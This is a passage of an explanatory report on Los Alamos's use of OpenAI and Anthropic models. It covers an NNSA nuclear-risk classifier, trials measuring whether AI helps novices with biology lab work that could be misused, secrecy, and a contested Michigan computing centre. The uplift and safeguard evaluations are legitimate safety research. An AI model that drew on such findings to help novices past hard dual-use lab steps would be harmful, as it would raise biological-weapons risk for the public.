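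They also warn that giving AI models access to sensitive nuclear data could help other countries or groups build weapons. Venado's closed network removes one way for the data to leak, but an insider could still leak it.

The nuclear-risk classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA is a useful test of Khlaaf's complaint about self-assessment. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they generated hundreds of artificial test cases from the NNSA's example prompts. Anthropic then judged that the classifier "appears to strike the right balance" between blocking too much and too little.

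That verdict is the company's own, and outsiders cannot easily check it. But government specialists supplied the examples, which is much better than having a company guess what a dangerous nuclear question looks like. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* says that the classifier already works well on real conversations, and offers the method to other developers. Anthropic can presumably keep running the classifier whatever the government decides about its contracts. Improving it would be harder without the NNSA, so a dispute over military use could weaken a safeguard that both sides wanted.

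### The insulin experiment

In biology, Los Alamos and OpenAI similarly set out to measure uplift, meaning how much better a person does a task with an AI model's help than without it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) reported that earlier work had found GPT-4 gave people "a mild uplift" on written tasks related to biological threats. The laboratory wanted to know whether AI could also help people carry out experiments, which is much harder than describing them.

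*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Each could try twice to make E. coli bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The task is safe and common, and takes about three days. Five volunteers, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, while the other five had only the internet.

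| Result | o1 and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Chemical analysis confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The group with AI did better on every measure, but there were only ten volunteers, and four of them finished on the first attempt. If AI made no difference, three or more of those four would be in the AI group by chance about a quarter of the time. An expert also helped volunteers who got stuck, help that a lone attacker could not count on. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study was too small for statistical significance and call the results "consistent with" uplift.

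The laboratory was less careful in its publicity. Five months before the paper came out, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) said the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors".

The researchers' observations may be more useful than the scores. In early trials they used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Volunteers found the voice and video distracting and went back to text. The o1 model seemed to fix the red-button error, but its long answers slowed people down. The researchers suggest that safeguards could work well at the point where a novice has to operate real equipment, for example if a model refused to explain how to use certain machines.

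A much larger trial gives a better idea of the size of the effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range runs from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

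AI helps novices much more on a computer than at the laboratory bench. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on biology tasks that need no bench work. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets that allowed a comparison. Los Alamos was therefore right that written tests alone would give a misleading picture. However, the two bench studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how much a newer model would help.

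### Tester and user

Los Alamos examines the dangers of OpenAI's models and also relies on them, so if it wants access to the next model, it has some reason not to embarrass the company. This concern is an inference from the published facts, and no named critic appears to have raised it publicly. One of the four researchers on the insulin study, Nick Generous, works in the National Security AI Office, which builds the laboratory's partnerships with technology companies. OpenAI provided the models for the study, and the researchers thank two of its employees for technical assistance.

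The researchers disclosed all of this, and the laboratory's own research fund paid for the work. There is no sign that anyone softened the results, which are mostly unfavourable to OpenAI. The researchers found that its products may help novices with work that could be misused, and that one product described buttons that did not exist.

Timing is a better reason for doubt. The paper appeared in December 2025, months after the laboratory began running the newer o3, so the study could not have informed the decision to install that model. It was not meant to, since the fear is about untrained people using public chatbots, and Venado's users are scientists with security clearances. But Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that such experiments are too slow to repeat for every new model. They propose that researchers do a few large studies and use the results to develop quicker tests to run on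 each release.

The laboratory might also withhold future results, especially if they show that a model is dangerous. This too is an inference, and the record so far is evidence against it, because Los Alamos published the pilot study with each volunteer's results. Withholding some details would be sensible, since a full account of how AI helped someone past a difficult step could help others get past it too.

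The laboratory defends the work by arguing that nobody can manage a risk without measuring it. Erick LeBrun, a Los Alamos scientist, said when the study began that the dangers of advanced AI in biology "remain largely unexplored". That is a persuasive case for testing, but a less persuasive one for having a weapons laboratory do it, because Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at a small research organisation called Active Site, ran a trial 15 times the size. Los Alamos has more to offer where a test requires secret knowledge of real threats, which an outside group could not get.

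Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI told Scientific American that if the Genesis Mission speeds up biology, some of the results could be dangerous, such as synthetic biology research that amounts to a roadmap for a bioweapon. Testing chatbots on beginners would not catch this risk, because the danger lies in what trained scientists discover. Sokhansanj wants the Department of Energy to spend some of the Genesis money on countermeasures and on cybersecurity to keep others from stealing its scientists' findings, but he does not ask it to stop the work. Los Alamos, Livermore and the department did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

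## Secrecy and the public's say

Some people fear that a company or a chatbot could leak nuclear secrets from Los Alamos, while others object that the public cannot learn what the laboratory uses the models for or how often they are wrong. Venado's closed network makes leaks less likely, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing what the model does.

### Could the model leak secrets?

The network is closed, so scientists' questions do not reach OpenAI's servers. The company's cleared researchers may see secret material when they advise the laboratory, but trusting an outside organization with such material is hardly new, because a contractor already runs the whole site.

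The harder problem is limiting what people already inside the network can learn. A security clearance does not entitle someone to every secret, and a model that searches a large archive could piece together facts that one person would never have found alone. Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, described the appeal of this ability in an interview for Exchange Monitor's *Proposed UMich data center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research* (2026), calling the records of past nuclear tests "voluminous and hard for any single person to kind of absorb". A model that helps scientists absorb those records would also help a spy among them. The tapes that Gary Grider keeps off any accessible network suggest that the laboratory has not made everything available.

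Mason also spoke of filling "the gaps in the training data" of openly available AI tools, which lack classified information because the government does not share it. He may have meant training models on secret data, but his remark is too brief to be sure, and he was not speaking specifically about OpenAI's model.

So the fear of a leak to OpenAI is fairly weak on what is known. The complaint about public ignorance is much stronger.

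### What the public can and cannot learn

| Subject | What OpenAI and the laboratory have announced | What they have left out |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | OpenAI will review uses and advise on safety; three laboratories share the model | Price, end date, and whether OpenAI can refuse a use |
| Uses | Broad fields, such as plutonium ageing and biological threats | Individual tasks and the number of users |
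| Evaluations | A small study of whether o1 helps beginners in biology | Any test of o3 on weapons work |
| Errors | Nothing specific | How often the model is wrong, and whether a mistake has caused harm |

Some of this silence is reasonable. A foreign government could learn a good deal about weapons designers' work from a list of the questions they ask. But it is hard to see what an adversary would learn from the price, or from the number of proposed uses OpenAI's reviewers have turned down. Scientists also used the model for a range of other research before Venado joined the classified network, and the laboratory could report how often the model was wrong in that work.

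Committees of Congress, the Government Accountability Office (which audits federal programmes for Congress) and the Department of Energy's inspector general could each examine the installation without making secrets public. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory mentioned a review by any of them when announcing the agreement, and the critics do not cite one. There may have been a classified review, but it would not tell the public much.

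Residents have more say over buildings, water and power lines than over AI models, because those need permits, utility connections or an environmental study. Installing a model on an existing computer needs none of these. This may be one reason the most persistent public questioning of the laboratory's computing plans has come from a Michigan township and concerns a project in which OpenAI has no announced part.

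### The computing centre in Ypsilanti Township

The University of Michigan and Los Alamos want to build a supercomputing centre in Ypsilanti Township, near the university's campus in Ann Arbor. It is not an OpenAI project. The university's announcement, *U-M, Los Alamos to develop AI research facility in Michigan* (2024), described a centre for AI and high-performance computing that would strengthen research in science, energy and national security.

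The University of Michigan puts the cost at $1.25 billion. Los Alamos would contribute $300 million and the state $100 million, while the university would pay $220 million and arrange financing for the other $630 million. Los Alamos would get a 240,000-square-foot building, partly for classified research. The university would get its own building of about 50,000 square feet for research it can publish.

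The clearest statement about weapons came at an open house in Ypsilanti in January 2026, when a student newspaper reporter asked Patrick Fitch, the laboratory's deputy director for science, technology and engineering, whether Los Alamos would use its part of the centre for nuclear weapons research. "The short answer is yes," Fitch replied, according to The Michigan Daily's *Los Alamos confirms UMich data center to be used for nuclear weapons* (2026). He described a "loop" in which spending on national security helps basic science, which then helps weapons work. Two weeks later, a laboratory spokesperson confirmed by email that the research would extend to plutonium pits, according to Salem's *Proposed UMich computing center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research* (2026).

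In a letter quoted by Capitol Releases, Debbie Dingell, who represents the township in Congress, called the open house a "show-and-tell" that left residents without answers. The university's president, Domenico Grasso (2025), acknowledged to her that the university had held an earlier open house on its own campus. University leaders first took part in a town hall in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Ypsilanti Township residents oppose University of Michigan data center plan* (2026). By then the project had been public for 21 months and the university had chosen the site.

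### What officials told residents

On June 24, 2026, Dingell (2026) sent Grasso and Mason 21 questions. She asked whether the centre would produce nuclear weapons, how its modelling would advance them, and how the centre would affect the township's power, water and emergency services. Residents had repeatedly told her that the centre would be involved in producing weapons.

Grasso and Mason replied on July 10, ruling out making or storing weapons, plutonium pits or any other nuclear material at the site (Grasso 2026). They were vaguer about research than Fitch had been six months before, writing that the laboratory's work there "could also address needs" for nuclear deterrence. They added that it would be "reasonable to assume" that computers paid for from the laboratory's budgets contribute to nuclear security.

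By September the university was more direct. Steve Ceccio, who leads the project for the university, said the centre's primary purpose would be to continue the classified work Los Alamos already does, including research on nuclear weapons (Epperson, 2026, *U-M’s proposed computing center draws concerns over role in nuclear weapons modernization*). Asked about the difference between maintaining old weapons and designing new ones, he called it "all a continuum of activities". The university's public questions-and-answers page describes the weapons research more narrowly, as keeping the existing stockpile safe and reliable.

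None of these statements is a plain lie. Dingell asked whether the centre would produce weapons and was told it would not. But warheads are not assembled in computing centres, so this reassurance did not address what worried most informed critics. The same university page also says that facilities handling "sensitive information" belong on specialised federal sites, not in university settings, which is hard to reconcile with its listing classified research among the centre's uses.

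Epperson found that the university and the laboratory referred most specific questions to each other. Neither would estimate how much of the computing would go to weapons. Dylan Spaulding, a senior scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Epperson that universities have long worked with the weapons laboratories, but that this project may differ in how much of it is classified.

Poor information also allowed exaggeration. The township's board formally opposed the project on June 16, saying it had been classified as a "Tier 1 High Value Target Risk". Grasso and Mason replied that no state or federal agency had classified it that way and that the phrase came from the township's own resolution. Spaulding and Stewart Prager, a Princeton physicist who is also critical of the project, thought the centre was unlikely to make the township a target.

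### The university's earlier weapons laboratory

Some of the criticism comes from inside the university. Joy Rohde, a historian at its Ford School of Public Policy, compares the centre with the Willow Run Laboratories, which the university ran near Ypsilanti from 1946 for mostly classified military research. Rohde (2026) writes in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?* that staff there worked on missiles and on sensors that American forces used to detect guerrillas in Vietnam. After years of protest, the university adopted rules in 1968 against research whose specific purpose was to "destroy human life", and in 1972 it cut its ties with the laboratories.

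Rohde's most useful point is that the university would know less about secret work on its property than it did during the Cold War. At Willow Run, a committee of university officials with security clearances reviewed the contracts and results. Officials admit that, at the new centre, the university will most likely not know what Los Alamos is doing in its building.

Rohde also argues that the partnership will pull other research towards weapons. Military sponsors once used the phrase "painting projects blue" to describe how scholars recast their work to suit defence funding. Even philosophers at Willow Run did this. It could happen again, but Rohde is predicting this from history. Rohde objects to the centre if the university's scientists stay apart from the weapons work, because it then adds little to teaching, and also objects if they join in. No design could satisfy both objections, which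 fits the brief's position that large secret laboratories do not suit universities at all. Rohde asks for a binding decision involving faculty, students, staff and residents.

### How much power the township has

The public has very little say in law. The university is exempt from local zoning and building rules and pays no property tax, according to Giella's *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* (2026). In June, Democrats in the Michigan House introduced a bill to end the university's power to bypass local rules when it buys land.

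Opposition was sometimes only partial. In February 2026 township leaders told the regents, the university's governing board, that they would prefer the old Willow Run site. The university studied that site for months but rejected it over contamination and property problems, and in August it chose 124 acres on Textile Road.

Local people had more leverage over water. In April a local vote to deny the project water led to a moratorium, according to Slashdot's *Community Votes to Deny Water to Nuclear Weapons Data Center*, a summary of a 404 Media report. Ceccio had said in February that the centre would use 500,000 gallons a day from the local utility. In July Grasso and Mason wrote that they were "pivoting" to explore a closed cooling system that could almost eliminate this use. By November the university was still comparing several systems and had not promised residents a lower limit. It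 estimated that the centre could use up to 650,000 gallons a day at full size.

On November 19, the regents voted seven to one to approve $785 million in construction costs and $5 million over five years for the surrounding area. Paul Brown, who voted against, had said in August that the university was forcing the project on residents in a way that "looks like environmental racism". The United Tribes of Michigan has asked for consultation because the area includes burial sites. The university says a preliminary search found no culturally sensitive material on its land. Township officials say they will use every legal means to stop the centre (Allnutt, 2026, *‘We don't want your community benefits’*).

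Harb (2026) reported on December 5, in *Critics Call Michigan Data Center a “Trojan Horse” for Nuclear Research*, that the university was still going ahead with the centre. Construction should begin in late 2027, and the centre should open in 2030 or 2031.

Los Alamos's contribution is less certain. The university says on its page that the laboratory "will directly contribute" $300 million under an agreement, but Grasso told Dingell that Los Alamos had committed no funds, and a laboratory spokesperson told Giella that the classified centre is not in the NNSA's budget plans for future years. The regents have therefore approved a building mainly for a federal tenant whose parent agency has not budgeted for it. If the money never comes, the university could be left with a large debt and an empty building, a risk that deserves at least as much attention as the weapons question.

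### Water and power in New Mexico

Rohde writes that Los Alamos is looking to Michigan partly because its home site is running short of space and water for supercomputers. People in New Mexico have made a similar point about the laboratory's growth there.

In March 2026 the NNSA finished a site-wide environmental review of how the laboratory's plans up to 2038 would affect its surroundings. The agency compared three plans, each including everything in the one before it, and chose the largest, which includes another supercomputing complex. The forecasts below come from the NNSA's *Final Site-Wide Environmental Impact Statement* (2026).

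| | Average, 2017–2023 | Projects already approved | With modernisation | With expansion (chosen) | Present limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, million gallons a year | 271.5 | 294 | 306 | 504 | 542 |
| Electricity, million kilowatt-hours a year | 440 | 621 | 658 | 810 | 651 |
| Average annual peak demand, megawatts | 70 | 86.7 | 92 | 110 | 116 |

The widely quoted figure of 1.4 million gallons a day is the annual forecast of 504 million gallons divided by 365. It covers the entire laboratory, which already uses about 740,000 gallons a day, so the increase would be about 640,000 gallons a day.

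Most of that increase has little to do with pits. The approved projects, which include pit production, together account for only about a tenth of the extra water, while about 85% appears only in the expansion plan. The NNSA attributes the growth in water and electricity use mainly to cooling the new supercomputers and running a new X-ray laser. Its summary does not separate the two, or divide the supercomputers' work between AI and weapon simulations. AI may well account for a large part of the increase, but nobody can calculate its share from these figures, let alone the share of OpenAI's model.

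For electricity, by contrast, approved projects account for nearly half of the forecast increase, and the NNSA says that pit production is the main reason operations will grow under those plans. Pit production also matters more for radioactive waste. The NNSA expects 840 cubic metres a year of waste contaminated with plutonium and similar elements under the approved plans, and only 849 with the full expansion. The computers and the laser are therefore the first concern for water, but not for plutonium waste.

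Joni Arends, who directs Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety, objects to both the amount of water the laboratory would use and its purpose. She says in High Country News' *Nukes and AI require 1.4 million gallons of water a day* that the laboratory would use more water in a day than an average farmer uses in a year, "but farmers are growing food". The aquifer also supplies Santa Fe and several tribes, and water levels in the wells at Los Alamos have fallen by one to two feet a year since the 1970s.

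The NNSA responds that pumping the aquifer "at current rates" is probably sustainable for hundreds of years, and that the laboratory would stay within its water rights. But the laboratory plans to use nearly twice as much water as it does now, which an assurance about current rates doesn't fully address. Philo Shelton, who manages the county's utilities, said the laboratory will need reclaimed water to grow and that talks about the amount are at an early stage. The county has also shut a productive well as a precaution, because toxic chromium from past laboratory work had spread close to it.

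Mason wrote in *Why we need supercomputers — and electricity* (2024) that Venado's chips do more calculations than earlier ones, usually with less power. But total demand has kept rising. "We are becoming much more power intensive," Mark Davis, the deputy director for mission operations, told the county council in May 2026. He expected the two existing power lines to approach capacity by 2028 and mentioned OpenAI and Nvidia as partners in the laboratory's AI push, according to Exchange Monitor's *Los Alamos lab faces increasing electric power demands amid AI growth* (2026).

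The laboratory wants a third power line, which would run 14 miles and cross the Caja del Rio plateau. Local people have fought it, but the NNSA says no alternative would be as reliable. The line would raise the power the laboratory can import from 116 to 200 megawatts. The expanded laboratory could need 171 megawatts in its busiest month, so the expansion depends on the line. The NNSA nevertheless counted the line among the projects already approved, and relied on it to conclude that the power supply would be adequate.

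### Whether the environmental review gave people a choice

The NNSA took comments on a draft of the study for 90 days in early 2025 and held public hearings. The underlying environmental law still stands, but a White House council's regulations for applying it lapsed on April 11, 2025. High Country News overstates this change when it reports that an order rescinding the law took effect a day after comments closed. The NNSA finished the study under looser rules and removed passages tied to earlier presidential orders on climate and environmental justice.

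The public's choice was also narrow. All three plans involved growth, even the "No-Action" plan, which has 22 new facilities. The NNSA dismissed reducing operations and moving money from weapons to cleanup, because neither would let the laboratory fulfil its mission. People could comment on how much Los Alamos should grow, but the agency had ruled out shrinking it before comparing the plans' effects.

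Other objections have little to do with computing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *DOE Plans to Pave Pueblo People’s Cultural Sites* (2026) argues that the planned parking, bus station and solar panels would damage places that matter to neighbouring Pueblos. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Final Los Alamos Lab Site-Wide Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) criticises the government for putting off a full cleanup until pit production ends.

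The Los Alamos Study Group has found a more basic fault. In February 2026 the NNSA told the laboratory to work towards at least 60 pits a year. The review published in March assumed at least 30, and although it allowed for as many as 80, that was only for a temporary surge. In the group's *NNSA releases final LANL Site-Wide Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), its director, Greg Mello, calls the analysis "incomplete and therefore inaccurate" and says it came more than five years after the decision to make pits at Los Alamos.

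The NNSA is preparing a separate national review of pit production, which may fill some of the gap. Ted Wyka, who manages the agency's Los Alamos office, also promised a supplementary analysis "if our requirements are increased or changed". The instruction to make more pits had come three weeks before the local press reported his promise.
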